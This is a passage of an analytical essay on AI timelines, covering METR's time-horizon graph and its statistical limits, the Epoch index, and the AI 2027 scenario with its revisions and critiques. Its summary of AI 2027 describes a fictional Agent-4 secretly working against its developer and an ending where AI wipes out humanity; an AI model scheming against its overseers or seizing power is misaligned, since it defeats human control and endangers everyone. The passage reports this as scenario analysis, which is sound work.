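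A respected median also makes people who expect faster progress look foolish. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers said the article repeated company hype. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming success in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". LEAP did not cause either reaction, but a median from hundreds of experts gives critics a stronger reason to dismiss such forecasts. Publishing the spread of answers as prominently as the median would show officials that many well-informed people expect much faster progress.

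Forecasts that predict change too early also do harm. If a government had spent heavily in 2025 to support millions of workers it expected to lose their jobs to AI within a year, it would have wasted much of the money, and the panel would have advised it correctly. But it would be a mistake to treat the panel's economic forecast as reassurance about dangerous abilities, because the panel's record is much worse on AI's abilities than on its economic effects.

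Unlike most experts who advise governments, the institute's forecasters wrote down numbers that anyone could check, and the institute published their failures. Officials who read the panel's forecasts of test scores can now take into account that past ones were too low. It is less clear how much they should adjust new forecasts, because forecasters who have heard the same criticism may already have adjusted them.

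## Extending the trend in how long a task AI can do

LEAP's members underestimated, among other things, the length of task that AI can complete. The best-known measure of this is a graph from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Many people extend the graph's line to predict when AI will be able to do a month's work, or a year's. Kurzweil's chess forecast extended a direct measure of playing strength, while Moravec had only the speed of computers to extend. METR measures what AI can do, but only on certain kinds of task.

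### From stopwatch to graph

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began by collecting 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timing people on them. Picking a certain type of file from a list of four takes a person about three seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes about eight hours.

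Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would distort an ordinary average. The researchers then gave each AI system the same tasks, about eight times each, with tools for writing and running code. A program scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

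AI fails more often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to each system's results. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives the chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where the researchers choose h and β to match the system's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. The value of h is therefore the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, which METR calls its 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.86, for example, the chance is 80% for a 12-minute task and 36% for a two-hour task.

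Finally, they plotted each horizon against the system's release date, on a scale where each step up multiplies the horizon by the same amount. The points lay close to a straight line, which on this scale means that the horizon doubled at a steady rate. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the graph, with 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

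The table combines values from Kwa and colleagues, METR and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | about 16 hours |

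A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

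### From 12 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to 167 hours, the working hours in a month. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. Starting from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8

At four months per doubling, close to the rate since 2023, this takes about 15 months, until spring 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes about 27 months, until spring 2028.

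But 12 hours is a very rough figure. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Starting the same calculation from 5 hours or from 66 gives very different dates.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
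| 12 hours | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |

Later evidence does not settle which rate is right. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours is about what either rate would give a few months after February, and METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. By November, nine months after Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon should have been about 57 hours at the faster rate and 29 hours at the slower one. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports Todd's estimate that the best available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is closer to the slower rate, but Todd based it on Anthropic's internal capability index, not on timed tasks.

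On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

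In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029, or in 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. The 2029 date already looks too late. The blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar error. Its median guess for the end of 2026 was a 24-hour horizon, but METR had already measured half that by February.

### Hume, Goodman and the next point on the graph

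The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that past experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. Bread has always nourished people, but if we expect it to do so tomorrow because such expectations have been right before, we are assuming what we need to prove. This argument applies equally to bread and AI, so it is no special reason to distrust METR's graph, but it does show that every forecaster relies on some assumption besides the data.

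In the twentieth century the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a problem that matters more here. Suppose we call an object "grue" if someone first examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we assume that the future resembles the past, these observations support predicting that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be grue, and therefore blue, just as well as they support predicting that it will be green.

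METR's data have the same problem. The rule that horizons keep doubling fits them, but the rule that horizons double until the end of 2026 and then stop fits them equally well. We can be confident that emeralds won't turn blue on some date because we know enough about what makes them green. We know much less about what makes time horizons grow, and growth could slow if money or chips run short, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

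To justify a date, a forecaster therefore needs to know more than the graph shows. They must know that a step on the scale will mean the same in the future as it did in the past, and that whatever caused the growth will continue. They also need a good reason to prefer one curve over others that fit about as well, and they must know which value on the scale corresponds to the milestone, which Moravec did not know.

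### Choosing a curve

METR tried two other curves on the data up to March 2025, a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. Steady doubling fitted much better than either. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like steady doubling, so the absence of a slowdown is weak evidence about whether one is coming. METR notes that tiny changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously.

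Kwa and colleagues point out that AGI, defined as an AI that can do whatever human experts can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. A quantity that doubles at fixed intervals never becomes infinite, so anyone who expects AGI in this sense should expect the doublings to come faster at some point.

Even a slight acceleration makes a big difference. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings then take 10.8 months instead of 12, and METR's measurements are too noisy to detect the difference. But infinitely many doublings would take only 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. If each doubling took four months, the horizon would be about six working years by then.

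The choice between these two curves matters more to a forecast of AGI than anything METR has measured, though it hardly affects a forecast of a year or so.

### What an hour measures

The unit on the graph is an hour of work by a skilled person who is new to the project. To see how much familiarity with a project matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real faults to fix in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

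The times for the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors, they got a human time horizon of only about an hour and a half, although they had paid for up to eight hours per task. They think this figure is misleadingly low, because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as a score 12 times better than a person's.

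Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single model's horizon. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that uncertainty about the human times could change single horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 2.3-fold error in the horizon would move the 167-hour date by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. The slope might change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

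The choice of tasks affects the slope more clearly. When METR changed its task collection for version 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models' horizons went down and newer models' horizons went up.

A doubling may also represent a different gain in ability depending on where it falls on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated each task's difficulty from how often 26 AI systems solved it. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly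 with each doubling of length, but the statisticians see no reason to expect the same pattern in tasks longer than those METR has used.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same increase, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, so nobody can say whether AI itself is improving exponentially. I think that is right about "capability" in general, but it matters less for predicting when AI will complete a 167-hour programming task, since that question is about the tasks themselves.

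### Whether the causes will last

Part of the growth came from more computing power. Between GPT-2 and early 2025, the amount that companies used to train their most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold. Kwa and colleagues doubt that companies can keep this up, though they expect better algorithms to make up for some of the slowdown.

The faster growth since 2024 may have a different cause, a training method called reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of companies' spending on computing. Companies can then no longer increase spending on reinforcement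 learning quickly just by shifting money from other training.

AI's growing role in AI research could have the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues expected this to become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours, which is roughly where they are now. METR has since attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's own AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

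A forecaster who extends the trend at one doubling every four months assumes that AI's help with research will arrive in time to replace the gains from reinforcement learning. This may well happen, but the forecaster needs evidence about research inside AI companies to support that assumption.

### From test tasks to real work

Even with a perfect forecast of when AI will be able to do 167-hour tasks, we would still not know what happens then. Kwa and colleagues say their forecast is about software tasks, not AGI. Their tasks also differ from most work in that a program can score the result, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the worker does not have to deal with anyone else.

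Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Kwa and colleagues had already tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. This is a good answer if messiness only lowers performance by a fixed amount, because that would delay the milestone without preventing it. But a computer could score even the messiest of these tasks.

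In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticizes AI hype, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Data from inside AI companies are a more direct check. Naam reports that on real work at OpenAI, AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take people about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. Extending METR's trend line for 80% success gives tasks 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

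Much of this gap may come from the choice of people, since METR's contractors were up to 18 times slower than people who knew the software. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would add a delay of only five doublings, or 20 to 35 months. But Naam also found that between June and October OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than METR's line would predict. Four months is too short a period to be sure this will continue, but if it does, the gap will keep growing, and adding a fixed delay to a date on METR's graph will not give the date for real work.

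Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since employers need reliable work. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours. From there, that horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2028 if it doubles every four months and in mid-2029 if it doubles every seven, roughly a year later than at 50% success.

For other purposes, a 50% success rate is enough. A mathematician needs a correct proof only once, and a criminal who fails to break into a network can often try again. But repeated attempts don't always succeed. GPT-5 failed every time at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, whereas a model with an even chance on every attempt would almost certainly succeed within ten. The success rate that matters, and therefore the predicted date, depends on the milestone.

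### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score by estimating together how difficult the tests are and how capable the models are. A model gains more from doing well on a test that most other models fail. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index can include so many tests because its scores are not in hours or any other familiar unit, but that this also makes the scores harder to interpret.

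Naam describes a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five points on the index. Doubling every seven months would then mean a gain of about nine points a year, and doubling every four months would mean a gain of 15. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which supports the faster rate.

The trend also seems to have steepened since late 2025, but the evidence depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make the change in slope much clearer. Marcus cites a graph on which even Claude Mythos Preview is close to the index's earlier trend.

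Because the two measures agree, the fast growth is less likely to be peculiar to METR's tasks. Their agreement does not resolve the concern that tests differ from real work, since most commonly used tests have answers that a computer can check. The index is also less useful than METR's graph for predicting when AI will reach a milestone, because nobody knows which score would correspond to AGI.

### What a simple graph adds to public debate

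Before METR's graph, following AI's progress meant comparing scores on dozens of tests. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI systems soon mastered each test, and researchers replaced it with a harder one whose scores were not comparable. METR put six years of models on one scale, in a unit everyone understands.

Policymakers have used this trend. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe an update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. They cite a rise in the 50% horizon from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August 2025. Officials can see from this that rules written for last year's systems may already be out of date, even if they don't accept any predicted date for AGI. Nguyen and Fithian say the graph of the trend also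 helped start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

METR also publishes its data and code, so outsiders can check the graph, and Nguyen and Fithian, as well as ErnestScribbler, have reanalyzed it. A new model tests the trend every few months, so mistakes are much easier to notice than in a forecast for 2050.

But many people misread the graph. The horizon is the time a person would need to do a task, and AI usually finishes several times faster. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, wrongly describes it as how long AI can keep working before it starts making mistakes. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI gets "twice as good" about every seven months, but doing two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks is not being twice as good at anything in particular. Second Thoughts found that many people took the original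 study to confirm that AGI would arrive within five years, when it was better evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the 2025 paper as careful but says METR is partly to blame because its blog and social media posts left out the paper's qualifications.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies compete for the longest horizon and that investors study each new data point for signs that the boom is ending. An investor who misreads 12 hours as a precise measurement, or as how long AI can now work alone, may invest a lot of money based on that mistake.

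I think the graph still does more good than harm. Without it, the same people would probably rely on company announcements, which are harder to check. METR could prevent some of the confusion by making the uncertainty as easy to see as the line. When Lee wrote about Claude Opus 4.6, readers had to hover over its point on METR's website to learn that the true figure might be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, rather than 12.

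## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

METR's graph shows how fast AI has improved, but not what happens once AI does much of the research that improves it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario of what might happen then. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story, backed by a quantitative model, in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In a shorter scenario written in August 2021, Kokotajlo had correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His co-author Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project.

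### The story

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In 2025, AI agents impress people in demonstrations but often fail at ordinary tasks. OpenBrain builds enormous data centers and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026, its Agent-1 system lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In mid-2026, the Chinese government begins to merge Chinese companies' research. By the end of the year, junior programmers are struggling to find work.

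In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses Agent-2 in January 2027 to triple the pace of its algorithmic progress. Chinese spies steal the model in February. Agent-3 takes over coding in March, and the remaining milestones follow within nine months.

| Date in the story | Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | Does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
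| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work in AI research |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every mental task |

In September, tests suggest that the newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against OpenBrain, the company that built it. A whistleblower tells the press in October, and a committee of managers and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

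### How AI speeds up its own development

The scenario depends on a number called the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in ten weeks without AI. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which grows at its usual rate. In June 2027, when the multiplier reaches 10, overall progress is therefore only about five times as fast as normal.

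The multiplier also grows much more slowly than the AI workforce. In March 2027, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because researchers must wait for computers to run their experiments and each additional coder helps less than the one before.

The forecasters dated the later milestones by estimating how long each step would take if only people worked on the software, then shortening that time to allow for AI's help. If AI makes the work 50 times faster, as it does at OpenBrain in September 2027, a step that would take people ten years takes about ten weeks. At 10 times faster, it would take a year. *AI 2027* therefore warns that the progress it describes for 2027 could happen up to about five times faster or slower.

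The date of the first milestone, the superhuman coder, came from a separate model with two versions. One version started with the date at which AI would reach the top scores on a test of AI research tasks, then added time for everything that makes real work harder than the test. The other extended METR's time horizons, and needed these main inputs:

- the current horizon at 80% success, which the forecasters set at 15 minutes;
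- the time it takes to double, about 4.5 months;
- whether later doublings take less time than earlier ones;
- the horizon that a superhuman coder would need;
- how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

A computer ran the model many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen, and the results formed a probability distribution. Some of these choices were little more than guesses. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, thought a month and a half would be enough. That 80-fold difference is more than six doublings, which at a steady 4.5 months each moves the predicted date by about 28 months.

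### A scenario is not a forecast

A forecast gives the probability of an event, while a scenario describes one way that many events could unfold together. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes this as a deliberate trade-off. He says his group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were valuable even when unlikely.

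Whether Chinese spies steal an AI model in February 2027 is a poor test of *AI 2027*. The group behind it compares the scenario to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan, which helps an army prepare even though no real war would follow the script.

The year in the title was the mode, the single year the group considered most likely, and the mode can come well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 75% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

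According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing the story and 2028 when it came out. Lifland's was 2031 when it came out. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, acknowledged at the time that events would probably move more slowly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he called it roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

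But readers of the story itself could easily miss this. The story calls the leap from research engineer to superhuman during 2027 "roughly our median guess", which is true of how long the leap would take but not of when it would start. The group did not add a clear note about the mode to the foreword until November 2025.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed technical criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), the main target is the version of the model that extends time horizons. The forecasters had given a probability of roughly 40% to 45% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

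T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)/a

months. As with any curve of this kind, the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date, here T/a months from the start. With T = 4.5 and a = 0.1, that is 45 months, whatever the horizon was at first.

The table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon, counting 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the extra speedup from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
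|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the second curve, starting with AI 60 billion times weaker delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. A Reddit user had tried this in the group's simulation, where the most likely date was still mid-2026 and the median was 2035.

The date is much more sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If each takes only 5% less, getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes 51 months instead of 37. Yet the original model used 10% in every run, and titotal found no good explanation for the choice.

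As titotal acknowledges, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years. But the odd result shows that the forecast date depended mostly on the curve's shape and little on METR's measurement of current AI. The forecasters therefore needed good reasons for that shape.

The group defended it in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Lifland repeated METR's argument about infinite horizons and added that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute ones. titotal doubts this is true of AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

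Lifland's arguments are good reasons to expect the doublings to speed up eventually, but they do not show that the speedup had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right amount. The group agreed that its original reasoning was underdeveloped and that many different curves can fit the same data.

It also admitted to outright errors, and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. One bug that titotal found, in the code for AI's effect on research speed, changed the forecast by about nine months. With Lifland's inputs, all the corrections together moved the median date for a superhuman coder in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The uncorrected model was therefore a poor guide to the date, though the corrected chance was still large enough to matter.

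### Later, then earlier

The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly, and the forecasts are not all for the same milestone. An "automated coder" is slightly weaker than a superhuman coder. It arrives when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The dates below are medians.

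| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
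| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In 2025 the group moved its forecast dates later, partly because it corrected its old model and then replaced it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group expected AI to help less before that point.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast for the automated coder earlier again. METR's updated graph showed faster growth, and the latest models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

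In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two new inputs, since nobody knew which time horizon would be enough. One was the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trusted most, was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

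5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028.

The weakest input is the current uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which was probably too high. Starting from 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

The August update also made all the group's forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Some members had been ignoring the possibility that governments would slow AI down, although the group's documents implied that their forecasts allowed for it.

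The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speedup that large by November at under 4%.

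All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They now count an AI researcher as superhuman if a company would rather rely on it than on the best people, which is a more practical test than the story's definition.

### How closely events have followed the story

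The group also uses the scenario as a forecasting tool, comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's and adjusting the predicted dates of later events to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, published in early 2026, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August the figure was between 70% and 90%.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has an automated coder by January 2027, about 21 months after the scenario came out. At 75% of that pace, the same progress would take 28 months and end in August 2027.

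This method is simple, and it is hard to manipulate after the fact because the group has to use predictions it has already published. But the estimated pace depends on which predictions are included and how they are weighted. In the first review, 7 of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 equally gave a pace of 75%, while averaging by category gave about 65%, and the group preferred the lower figure. The group also grades its own predictions, though it publishes its judgments for others to check.

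The scenario's technological predictions have held up better than its political ones. By August, the group considered the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", seems wrong. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. The gap between the real American companies was also much smaller than the gap between OpenBrain and its rivals, and the real companies had worse security. The biggest measurable error was about public attention, since the survey the group had chosen showed no growth in the share of people who saw AI as a major issue.

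Three months after that review, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings are compatible, because the August figure combines many measures while the November one covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. That effect matters most for what happens next, but it is harder to measure than a test score or a company's revenue. The internal OpenAI and Google data that Naam collected suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario assumed.

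### Responding to evidence or fitting anything

A group that revises its dates several times in nineteen months may be following the evidence closely, or it may have a model so flexible that it can justify whatever the group currently believes.

Kokotajlo's dates have moved both ways, later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026, unlike the main date in the surveys of AI researchers. This is a point in the group's favor. The group named a specific cause for most of the changes, such as new measurements or a bug.

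The inputs that nobody can measure are more worrying. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon from three years to one without a measurement that called for the change. This removed about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new estimate of the growth rate. A forecaster who can change such a number after being impressed by a new model could also change it to keep a favorite date.

Agreement between methods can be misleading for the same reason. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for an automated coder. He had not worked out the results in advance, but he chose the uncertain inputs for all three with a rough date already in mind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its authors may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Their agreement would have been better evidence if different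 people had set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's answers.

The model gave the November surprise a probability under 4%, which shows at least that it could be wrong, unlike a model that can fit any outcome. But the group then used the same model to produce a new date, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times. Half of these had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

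This procedure is right if the model is sound, but such a surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the group had been 80% sure that its model was about right, and had given a speedup this large a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the speedup, it should be only about 35% sure of the model. The futures the group kept are also the most unusual ones under the model, so nobody had been able to test them against events.

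Lifland and colleagues seem to know this. They looked for why the model had failed, reached no firm conclusion, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. They also tried several simpler methods, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Those dates do not depend on the strange futures, so they support a forecast of 2027 or soon after better than the filtered model does. But many of the methods use the same few estimates of how much AI is helping, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

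Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this acceleration. If he is right, they updated too slowly rather than chasing every new result.

If, at the start of 2028, no company would give up its human researchers for AI, the group's new forecast was probably wrong. The forecast makes an exception for a "substantial deliberate slowdown", which could lead to an argument about whether it failed. The group could prevent this by saying now how large a slowdown would count.

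### What people remember

*AI 2027* reached far more people than any report on biological anchors. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks, and a video about it drew millions of views. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended it as a way to notice important questions, though he noted that nobody can see the future.

The detail that attracted these readers also made the work easy to check. The group published its code, which let outsiders find errors that moved a median by more than two years. It also dated its predictions, so anyone can see that it was right about coding and wrong about China. Nothing that happened in 2026 could have contradicted a vague warning that AI might soon become very powerful, so nobody would have learned anything from one. The group also offered prizes for competing scenarios, and titotal wrote one.

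Most people, though, will remember only the year. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. The AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, which made a change of two or three years look larger. Some had also implied that the group was once confident about 2027. By April the group was moving its predicted dates earlier, so a reader who had concluded from the coverage that the danger had receded would have been reassured just as the evidence began to suggest the opposite.

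The group is partly responsible for this confusion because it put 2027 in the title. If superintelligence arrives in 2031, Lifland's best-known work will look like a failed prediction even though his original median for AGI will have been very accurate.

titotal's concern is more immediate, that people will make life decisions based on a shaky model. Lifland answers that they cannot avoid relying on some guess. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AI is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. In his example, a student who sees a 10% chance of AGI before graduation could sensibly decide to go anyway.

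This is a good defense of publishing probabilities but a weaker one of publishing a story, because the student needs the 10% figure, and a vivid account of 2027 is more likely to leave the impression that AGI will arrive before the final exams. Mowshowitz's advice is safer for anyone who remembers only the year. He rejects any plan that needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

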